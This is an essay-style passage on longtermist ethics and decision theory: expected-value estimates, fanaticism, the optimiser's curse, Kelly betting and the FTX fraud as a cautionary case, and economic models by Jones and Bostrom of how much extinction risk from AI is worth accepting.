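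Greaves and MacAskill define the far future as starting surprisingly late, say a hundred years from now. They call an option "near-best" if its benefit is proportionally close to the largest available. They measure benefits relative to wasting the money or time, and judge options by the information available now rather than by how things turn out. They consider how a society or a person should spend money that can go to any cause, and which career a person should choose.

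"The Case for Strong Longtermism" gives a main estimate of 10^24 expected future people, a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted estimate of 10^14. The restricted estimate assumes that ten billion people live on Earth in each of the next 10,000 centuries, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species. The higher two allow for space settlement and conscious digital beings. If people settled the Milky Way, there could be 10^36 lives, so even a 0.01% chance of this adds 10^32 to the expected number. The largest scenario a planner thinks possible therefore accounts for almost the whole estimate.

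Their near-future benchmark is mosquito nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table gives their estimates of what $100 would achieve for the far future, in lives or the equivalent.

| Purpose of the spending | 10^14 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^24 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
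| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Reducing risks from superintelligent AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

All three beat the nets on the low and main estimates, but only the spending on AI beats them on the restricted one, and that row has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assumed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is cautious compared with the 1% to 10% they found in expert opinion. But they also assumed, without hard data, that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.

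They do not claim that most of the world's spending should go toward the future. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney likewise note in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of the view.

### What the view says about doing harm

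Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism, as a claim about value, by comparing the best near-future benefits with the best far-future benefits available without net harm in the near future. This claim doesn't give anyone permission to harm people for the sake of the future. They argue separately that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and no serious side-constraint forbids it. A side-constraint is a moral rule, such as the one against torture, that limits what people may do even for a good result.

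They also ask whether their view could justify atrocities, such as whether the guillotine was justified if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic. They think not, because constraints this serious are absolute or close to it, and because there is almost always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good without violating them.

The second reason protects people only if the planner will accept slightly less than the maximum. Suppose the planner in the opening example finds a harmless project that is one part in 5,000 less likely to succeed. The harmless project scores 999,800 and the harmful one 999,900, so a planner that maximises the score chooses the harmful one. A planner that accepts any near-best option can avoid the harm by giving up 0.01% of the total.

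Defenders of longtermism can reply that the readiness to trade one person's harm for another's benefit comes from consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) discuss the philosopher Philippa Foot's case of a driver who can save five people from the rising tide only by running over someone on a narrow path. A consequentialist who considered only that afternoon's effects would drive on. Wilkinson (2023) stresses in *How to neglect the long term* that longtermism does not require people to help the future "by whatever means are necessary".

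The reply is right about where the trade-off comes from, but a long horizon still matters because it brings in larger benefits. Suppose a planner counts harm it does as 100 times worse than harm it fails to prevent. It will refuse to kill one person to save five, but it will still accept the project in the opening example, where the harm now counts as 10,000 against a million. A planner that looks one afternoon ahead rarely finds a benefit large enough to outweigh harm weighted this heavily.

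### A rule against harm that forbids almost everything

On the usual form of the constraint, the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to prevent an equal harm or provide an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts this should do as little as possible.

The argument begins with a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them were going to conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child does, including causing any car accidents, is partly a result of the drive. Not every drive will change who is born, but the risk is enough for the argument. Over the centuries, such a drive may lead to thousands of deaths that would not otherwise have happened and prevent about as many.

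A consequentialist can let these deaths and rescues cancel out. But if harm done counts double, a drive that causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 scores −1,000, which the benefit of getting groceries can't offset. Someone who stays at home only allows the deaths and rescues that follow, so those cancel out. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to rolling enchanted dice for a $1 prize, where the roll is as likely to kill a stranger as to save one.

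They mean this as an absurd result that counts against the constraint, and they reject several ways of avoiding it. The philosopher James Lenman holds that people need not take account of effects they could not foresee, but they reply that someone who acts recklessly can't foresee who the victims will be either, only that there may be some. They also reject the suggestion that harm doesn't count as yours if it comes about through other people's free choices, because that would excuse an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator.

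The way out of paralysis they find most promising is to act for the sake of the distant future. Lowering the risk of human extinction might outweigh centuries of unforeseeable harm, while a small benefit such as a better dinner can't. People could then escape paralysis only by devoting their whole lives to posterity. If that is right, the constraint leaves longtermism as the only permissible way to live, rather than protecting the present from it.

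Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, offers an answer that keeps the constraint against doing harm. Suppose a loose rock on a motorway bridge is likely to fall on the traffic, and someone swaps it for an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, the person who swapped it caused that death, even though the swap did not raise any driver's risk. Unruh thinks the trip to the supermarket is similar, because for any future person it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defends the general principle that when an act raises nobody's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

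MacAskill and Mogensen had already raised a difficulty for answers of this kind. They imagine a town considering whether to buy an ambulance programmed to run over a pedestrian whenever necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town would be safer with the ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think buying it would be wrong. Anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt Unruh's principle. But this judgement seems less secure than the one about Foot's driver, since each resident would have good reason to vote for the purchase.

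Under Unruh's principle, the constraint also covers most cumulative harm. A factory that discharges a pollutant into a lake raises the risk for everyone who will drink from it, so the constraint applies in full even if the harm is decades away and nobody can name the victims. It also applies to the project in the opening example, which is certain to make particular people worse off.

### Large harms to a few, tiny gains for many

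Some philosophers, called anti-aggregationists, deny that many people's small complaints can add up to outweigh one person's large one. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, which will make the passengers late. Most people think the bystander must stop the train however many passengers there are, but a planner that adds up the delays will let the man die if there are enough passengers. Some anti-aggregationists do allow adding when the harms are comparably serious, as when ten people face quadriplegia and one faces death.

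Curran applies this to a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise almost certainly die, or fund research that lowers a country's risk of a fatal AI catastrophe from one in a million to one in two million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it lowers each citizen's risk by only one in two million. Curran argues that so small a risk is too weak to compete with the patients' near-certain deaths, just as a tiny chance that a car will appear doesn't justify refusing to cross a road to help a choking child.

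Arthur could instead consider how many people will die, whoever they turn out to be. If each citizen's risk were independent of the others', the research would almost certainly save around 50 people, and he could justify his choice to the patients by saying so. But a catastrophe would kill everyone together, so the research has a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million people and otherwise saves nobody. Arthur would let ten people die while almost certain that the research would save no one. Curran concludes that anti-aggregationists should choose the treatment under either approach, and should reject most long-term projects for the same reason.

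Greaves and MacAskill reply that this argument proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other person, as can someone deciding whether to vote or to cut their carbon emissions, yet in at least some such cases people plainly have a duty to act. Greaves and MacAskill concede that none of these people passes up a chance to save many identified lives, whereas Arthur would. Curran accepts that the argument may also rule out much ordinary preparation for natural disasters, and that some readers will take this as a reason to give up anti-aggregationism.

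Another problem with the view is that the rule protecting a few people from large sacrifices also makes it very hard to count cumulative harm that is spread thinly over many people. Suppose a factory's discharge adds one in two million to the yearly risk of death of each of 100 million people, and so kills about 50 people a year. A planner who compares only one person's risk with another's would let the discharge continue rather than impose a heavy loss on the factory's owner.

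### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Someone who accepts adding up benefits may still distrust sums that depend on tiny probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill compare saving a thousand lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but choosing it almost certainly means that the thousand people die and no one is saved. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it requires people to give up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

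A simple remedy is to ignore every probability below some threshold. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that this means ignoring a risk just below the threshold whether it threatens one person or a million. Anyone who uses this remedy also repeats the error of the official who rounded each permit's damage down to zero, since someone can divide a serious risk into pieces that all fall below the threshold.

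The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that subtler remedies also have drawbacks. Suppose a planner can save 1,000 lives for certain. Each step then cuts the chance of success by 1% of its current value and multiplies the number of lives by ten. The first step gives a 99% chance of saving 10,000 people, which most would prefer. After about 2,750 steps, the chance is one in a trillion. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements is itself an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue.

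The chain resembles the self-torturer's dial, where each step looks worthwhile but the final result looks terrible. To avoid fanaticism, a planner has to refuse some step, however large the extra benefit. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They found that it leads to extreme risk aversion in some cases and makes some choices depend on facts about distant places that they cannot affect.

Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism are too great, though they count this among the weakest points in their case. They add that the probabilities may not be tiny for a society. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. That is ten times the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, against which people sensibly wear a helmet. Someone who gives $10,000 may change the risk of catastrophe by only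 one in ten billion, so the worry about fanaticism is more serious for individuals. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly argue that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

Many critics reject longtermism on moral grounds, whatever the facts about the future. Wilkinson argues that this position is also hard to accept, because such critics must deny that at most a one in 1,000 chance of improving the future could ever be better than a certain improvement in the lives of everyone alive today. Many of them also want to deny that the second outcome below is better than the first. The illustrative numbers represent each person's lifetime wellbeing.

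| | Ten people alive now | Future people | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 100 each | 1,000 people with 50 each | 51,000 | 50.5 |
| Second outcome | 50 each | 1,200 people with 100 each | 120,500 | 99.6 |

Large changes in policy alter who is born, so the two outcomes contain different future people. The first outcome is better for the ten people alive now and worse for nobody, since its future people would not exist in the second. Critics use this to defend the first outcome. But the second has higher total and average wellbeing, and slightly less variation between people. Anyone who prefers the first has to accept that an outcome can be superior in all three ways without being better.

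Wilkinson suspects that implications like this are harder to accept than longtermism. But a planner who accepts that a one-in-1,000 chance can be good enough isn't committed to acting on a one-in-a-million chance. Wilkinson concludes that opponents of longtermism would do better to argue about the facts.

### How long an effect lasts

One such fact is whether present actions make a lasting difference. The sceptical view, which Greaves and MacAskill call the washing-out hypothesis, is that the expected difference between two actions fades so quickly that their near-future effects matter most. They accept that this is true of some decisions.

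In a 2019 paper on what planners can know about the far future, Christian Tarsney represented the problem as a yearly chance that some unrelated event cancels the effect. This chance works like a discount rate. If it is 0.1% a year and the benefit in the opening example is due in 10,000 years, the benefit's expected value falls from a million to about 45, and the project fails the expected-value test. Tarsney found that the expected-value case for longtermism held up fairly well, but that on some plausible assumptions it depended heavily on tiny chances of enormous payoffs.

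Greaves and MacAskill answer by looking for persistent states, which are conditions whose expected duration, once the world enters them, is extremely long. Human extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. They argue that humanity's survival is another, so an action that makes survival even slightly more likely has an effect that doesn't fade over time.

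David Thorstad questioned the second half of this in 2023. High estimates of extinction risk imply that humanity will probably not last long even if it survives the present danger, though they also seem to make preventing extinction more urgent. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk completely would raise that to five. If the risk is 1% in every century, the same change would raise the average from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century.

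A constant extinction risk of 20% per century greatly lowers the estimated benefit of AI spending. With ten billion people per century, preventing one extinction this century saves an average of five centuries of human life, or 50 billion lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's other assumptions, $100 of AI spending then saves 0.05 lives, only twice as many as $100 spent on mosquito nets.

To get back to a very large expected value, a longtermist has to give some probability to the risk falling sharply after this century and staying low. If it fell to 0.01% per century, humanity could expect to last another 10,000 centuries. Giving this a probability of 1% raises the expected number of centuries saved from five to about 105, and the value of $100 to about one life. As with Weitzman's uncertain discount rates, the lowest rate dominates the average. But 95% of that value comes from a scenario that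 the planner thinks is 99% likely to be false. The dispute continues, and Wilkinson finds the philosopher Richard Chappell's reply to Thorstad persuasive.

A planner must also know what would help the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. They respond to this objection that people can only act on the information they have, and can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. That may show that the medieval planner was rational, but it gives no reason to trust the estimate that led to the violence.

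### The optimiser's curse

When a planner chooses the option with the highest estimated value, errors in the estimates don't simply average out. Suppose ten options are equally good and the planner's estimate of each contains a random error. Some estimates are too high and others too low, but the highest is almost certain to be too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006.

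*Optimizer's curse*, an online explainer, quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options all have a true value of zero. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the planner should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten options the figure is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.5. No single estimate is biased, but picking the highest produces a bias that grows with the number of options considered. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed, in a correction to their original results, that the overstatement shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

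The optimiser's curse biases planners towards distant benefits because the value of those benefits is so uncertain. Suppose a planner chooses the project with the highest estimated value from ten projects, each with a true value of 10. Five are near-term projects whose estimates have a standard error of 1, and five are distant ones whose estimates have a standard error of 100. The highest near-term estimate will average about 11 and the highest distant one about 126. The planner will choose a distant project about 97% of the time, although it is no better than a near-term one. Even if every distant project were harmful, with a true value of −10, the planner would still choose one about 93% of the time.

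The choice can then make real harm seem justified. A project with an estimated benefit of 126 but a true benefit of only 10 seems worth doing even if it is certain to cause a harm of 100 today. The harm is immediate and easy to measure, so its estimate has no similar error.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the planner already knew about projects of that kind, using Bayes' rule. If the true values of such projects average μ and have a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate x has a standard error of σ, the corrected value is

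μ + (x − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The fraction is close to 1 for a precise estimate, which the planner can use almost unchanged, and close to 0 for a very noisy one. Suppose μ is 10 and τ is 5. The near-term estimate falls only from 11.2 to 11.1, while the distant estimate falls from 126 to 10.3. The near-term project now has the slightly higher estimate, and neither project justifies a harm of 100. If all the estimates were equally noisy, the correction would not change their order, but it could still show that the best option is not worth the harm it causes.

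The planner needs values for μ and τ, which a hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate from the whole group of options. Two papers published a year apart used this method, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. The method works well for roads or vaccines, where the planner can check earlier estimates against results, but nobody has a record of how projects turned out after a thousand years.

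Without such a record, the planner's prior beliefs can determine its decision. Suppose a planner believes that one distant project in 10,000 is worth a million and the rest are worth nothing. It values each project at 100 before making any estimate, so even after a completely uninformative estimate, the project would justify a guaranteed harm of up to 100. The formula above avoids this result only because its prior, a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, makes a value of a million practically impossible.

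## Repeated gambles and yearly risks

A planner can reach disaster without any enormous benefit in sight, simply by taking a moderate risk often enough. If the chance of disaster is p each year, the chance of avoiding it for one year is 1 − p, and the chance of avoiding it for n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster in n years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

A yearly risk of 1% becomes 33% over 40 years.

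| Yearly risk | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% |

Suppose the operator of a dam can raise its yearly output from 1 to 1.2 by keeping the reservoir fuller, which adds a 1% chance each year of destroying the dam for good. If the operator counts only this year's output, the fuller reservoir is clearly better, with an expected output of 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.188 compared with 1. Over all years, the present value of its expected output is 1.188/(r + 0.01), where r is the discount rate, compared with 1/r for the safe level. At a discount rate of 3%, the fuller reservoir is worth 29.7 and the safe level 33.3, so an operator who approves the fuller reservoir one year at a time is making a mistake by their own standard. At 7%, the values are 14.9 and 14.3, so the operator chooses the fuller reservoir even knowing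 that the dam will probably be destroyed within a century.

The formula assumes that the yearly risk is constant and known. If engineers instead cut a 1% risk by 5% of its current level every year, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 18%. If the risk is constant but equally likely to be zero or 2% a year, the planner has to average the two chances of survival. After 200 years that average is 51%, compared with 13% for a known risk of 1%, because almost all of it comes from the zero-risk case. The lowest discount rate dominated Weitzman's averaging in the same way.

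### Staking everything each time

Suppose a gambler bets everything in every round, with a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02.

| Rounds | Expected wealth | Wealth after winning every round | Chance of having anything left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.10 | 32 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1,024 | 0.12% |
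| 20 | 1.49 | 1,048,576 | 0.00014% |

Ten rounds raise the gambler's expected wealth by 22%, but all of that expected wealth comes from the one case in 840 in which the gambler doesn't lose everything.

Choosing the number of rounds in advance does not help a gambler who maximises expected wealth, because each round adds 2% to it and the gambler will choose as many as the rules allow. If there is no limit, no number is best, and a gambler who never stops is certain to lose everything. The arithmetic is correct for someone who is risk-neutral, which means they care only about the expected amount. Most people are not risk-neutral about money, so maximising expected wealth is a mistake for them.

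### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Over many rounds, the share of wins settles close to its probability. A gambler who stakes a fraction f of current wealth on each of 1,000 rounds will typically win about 510 of them, and so multiply the starting wealth by (1 + f)^510 × (1 − f)^490. If q is the chance of winning, the average growth rate per round is

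q × ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2q − 1, which is 2% in this game. For bets at other odds, the best stake is the edge (the expected profit per pound staked) divided by the odds. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, gives the example of a 14% edge, for which the best stake is 14% of one's wealth at even odds but only 2.8% at five to one.

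The results after 1,000 rounds of the 51% game, starting with 1, are as follows.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 2% (Kelly) | 1.49 | 1.22 |
| 4% | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 400 million | 0 |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, while median wealth peaks at a stake of 2% and then falls. Overestimating the chance of winning is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it. A gambler who believes the chance is 52% will stake 4%, and if it is really 51%, their median wealth will not grow. The optimiser's curse makes such an overestimate likely when the gambler picked the bet because it looked best. Staking half the Kelly amount reduces the growth rate by only a quarter.

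A Kelly gambler never stakes everything unless a loss is impossible, but can still do very badly. Ziemba reports that he and a colleague ran 1,000 simulations of 700 bets in a row, each with a 14% edge. The worst Kelly run lost 98% of the starting money, while 166 runs multiplied it more than a hundredfold. Staking half as much cut the share of runs that ended without a gain from 13% to 5%, but it also cut the number that grew a hundredfold to one.

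### Samuelson's reply

The economist Paul Samuelson did not dispute Kelly's mathematics, but he objected for decades that nobody is obliged to maximise growth. In Samuelson (2011), *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a reprint of a 1979 essay, he grants that the growth-maximiser will almost certainly end up richer than someone who, like him, acts on his own tastes for risk. But a person may still prefer another strategy, because the rare cases in which maximising growth leaves them poorer may matter more to them than the usual gain.

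Kelly's rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which is right for someone who values every doubling equally, or in the Ramsey rule's terms, someone with an η of 1. People with other values of η should stake roughly 2% divided by η in this game, so 1% if η is 2 and 4% if η is a half. Someone who stakes 4% will typically see no growth, and accepts this for the chance of a large gain. Playing more rounds does not make that choice irrational. As η approaches zero, the gambler becomes risk-neutral and stakes everything.

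Repeating a bet does not make its risk harmless. Samuelson argued in *Risk and Uncertainty* that if losing $100 hurts, losing $10,000 over a hundred such bets must hurt too, however unlikely that loss is.

Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2026) made the disagreement precise in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. They proved that over a long horizon, expected utility usually depends on one or two patterns of good and bad periods, and that those patterns almost never occur. At a 10% stake in the 51% game, for example, half of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 560 wins, which are fewer than one in 1,000. People less cautious than the Kelly gambler end up planning for extraordinary luck, and more cautious people for extraordinary misfortune. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should plan this way.

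Ziemba accepts Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct but still recommends Kelly's rule, often with smaller stakes. The part of the argument that survives these objections is more limited than Kelly's admirers sometimes suggest, but it applies even to risk-neutral planners. Suppose the gambler has 100 to stake on a 51% chance of doubling it, and also has something worth V, such as a salary or a licence to operate, that ruin would end but a win would not double. Refusing the bet leaves 100 + V, while taking it gives an expected 0.51 × (200 + V), or 102 + 0.51V. The bet is worth taking only if V is below about 4, so a planner should refuse it if survival is worth even 5% of the stake.

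### Sam Bankman-Fried and the customers' money

That reason for caution disappears if winning doubles everything of value. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen described such a game to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who planned to give away most of his fortune. Each play had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. The transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), records that he first asked whether the second Earth would really double the total value and how anyone could know that the game worked as described. He then accepted the gamble as a pure hypothetical. He had just said that he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare.

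Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". The chance of still existing after ten rounds is one in 840.

FTX, once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Neumeister (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* that the appeals court found the evidence robust. Bankman-Fried told customers their money was safe while he spent it on real estate, political contributions and investments, and he falsified records to hide the transfers. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

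Customers have since recovered a good deal of money. FTX (2026) announced a fifth payment to creditors, of about $900 million, for July 31. FTX's stake in the AI company Anthropic substantially helped fund repayment, according to the journalist Molly White in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*. The courts held that the recovery made no difference to Bankman-Fried's guilt. The appeals court wrote that customers "were defrauded as soon as" he moved their money to Alameda, his trading firm, whatever he believed about returning it (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026). White reported from the sentencing that Kaplan compared him to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas and wins. Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court in September 2026 to review the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*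 (2026).

Within days of FTX's collapse, an opinion piece in Fortune (2022) blamed Bankman-Fried's decision-making philosophy for it. At the sentencing, both sides agreed that he reasoned this way. Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024) reported his lawyer's statement that he makes decisions "with math in his head" rather than malice in his heart. The prosecutor replied that Bankman-Fried would therefore do it again if the math seemed to justify it. Fortune (2024) reported that Judge Kaplan cited testimony from Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, that Bankman-Fried would accept a coin flip between destroying the world and making it twice as good. According to Coinage's *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years*, Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried had weighed the consequences of getting caught, "discounted by probability or improbability", against the gain from getting away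 with it.

Risk-neutrality could explain the size of the risks, but not why customers bore them. A risk-neutral trader can choose to stake only his own money, and an honest exchange would have asked customers whether they wanted their deposits in a trading firm. Customers lost money because Bankman-Fried took it without their agreement and lied to them. Someone who treats fraud as one more downside to weigh may find such lies easier to justify, and Kaplan, the judge, believed that this is what happened. That was an inference about motive, though, and Kaplan also thought that Bankman-Fried wanted political influence, a more ordinary reason to take other people's money. Fraud is the established cause of the losses, and risk-neutral reasoning probably contributed, but nobody can say how much.

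Bankman-Fried maintains that FTX always had more assets than debts and collapsed only because too many customers withdrew their money at once. The appeals court did not accept this as a defence. If he is right, FTX shows how a ruined gambler misses later gains, because its stake in Anthropic proved lucrative only after FTX had collapsed.

### Trading extinction risk for growth

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how long a society should use an AI technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his first model, each year of use raises consumption per person by about 10% and carries a chance p of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), where g is 10%, and humanity has survived with probability e^(−pT), the continuous version of (1 − p)^n. For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which any survivors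 keep their new standard of living for ever. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−pT) × u(c)

where u(c) is the yearly wellbeing that people get from consumption c, and being dead counts as zero. The discount rate does not matter here, because it scales the gains and the losses equally.

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as p × v is at most g, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If p is 2%, the expected loss is 12% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so the planner never uses the technology. If p is 1%, the expected loss is 6%, so the planner starts. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises, and the planner stops when v reaches 10.

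How soon that happens depends on η, the curvature of utility (Jones calls it γ). With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones finds the following.

| η | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When η is 1, v rises by 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of 2.7, so consumption must grow by a factor of 55 to raise v from 6 to 10. When η is 2, consumption needs to grow by only 57% for the same rise in v.

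The planner in the top row uses the same logarithm as the Kelly gambler, but the gambler would never risk ruin because the logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity. Jones treats death as only finitely worse than life today, so a large enough gain can make up for the risk. A planner whose wellbeing rose in direct proportion to consumption would never stop taking the risk. Expected consumption would grow by about 9% a year while the chance that anyone was still alive fell towards zero, as in Cowen's game.

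Deciding one year at a time leads to the same choices in this model. The survivors in year 39 face the same comparison of p × v with g that the original planner foresaw, and they continue for one more year. Forty yearly decisions, each correct by the planner's own standard, together carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. Someone who finds that unacceptable has to object to the model's curvature, its value of life or the zero it assigns to death.

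### Infinite consumption and longer lives

In Jones's second model, the risk comes only once, when society adopts AI, and he calculates the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. AI raises growth to 10% or, in the extreme case, makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

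| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Wellbeing has a ceiling when η is 2 or 3, so even infinite consumption adds surprisingly little to it. With an η of 2 and Jones's value of life, yearly wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, and ordinary growth would bring people part of the way there anyway. If η is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result Jones finds unappealing.

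The ceiling doesn't limit the gain from longer lives, because they add years instead of making each year better. In this model, the weight on future years falls by 2% a year, and 1 percentage point of that is the death rate. Halving the death rate slows the fall to 1.5% a year, which makes the same yearly wellbeing worth a third more in total. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

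A planner that cares more about the future is more cautious if AI only makes people richer, but much less cautious if AI also extends their lives. Jones lowers the discount rate so that the weight on the future falls by 0.55% a year without longer lives and by 0.05% a year with them. For an η of 2, the acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without longer lives. With longer lives, AI makes the future worth about eleven times as much, and the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

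Much of that jump comes from extra people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In an example with a constant number of births per year and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up" and says he aims to show how the answer depends on the assumptions. He notes that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse. The models also leave out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding safety progress during a pause, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is the best choice for some values. In a 2025 paper listed in his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones examines how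 much society should spend on reducing the risk.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the yearly risk that people already face. He compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to dangerous surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because refusing to play roulette is safe, whereas without superintelligence everyone alive today will eventually die.

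His simplest model covers only people who already exist, who have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when x is below about 97%.

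The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people gained only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Discounting matters almost as much. With a steady yearly risk of death, the expected value of future years declines in the same way as a fading harm, so the formula 1/(r + a) applies, with the death rate as a. At a discount rate of 3%, the remaining 40 years are worth about 18 and the 1,400 years about 33, which lowers the threshold to 44%. Bostrom also allows for people valuing extra years less when they already expect many, but the curvature he uses is only 0.26, which on its own would lower the threshold from 97% to about 93%.

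Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50%, researchers can cut it by a tenth of its current level each year, and 2.5% of people die every year in the meantime. Waiting a year at first raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, which far outweighs the deaths. Once the risk is down to 20%, another year raises the chance of success only from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%, which the deaths cancel out. The best wait is about nine years. In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years. The best plan is often to approach the technology quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment so that researchers can study the actual system.

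Bostrom acknowledges that no single launch date suits everyone, because the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young, who have more time to wait. Jones similarly found that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on growth. A planner that uses averages therefore imposes risks on some people that they would refuse.

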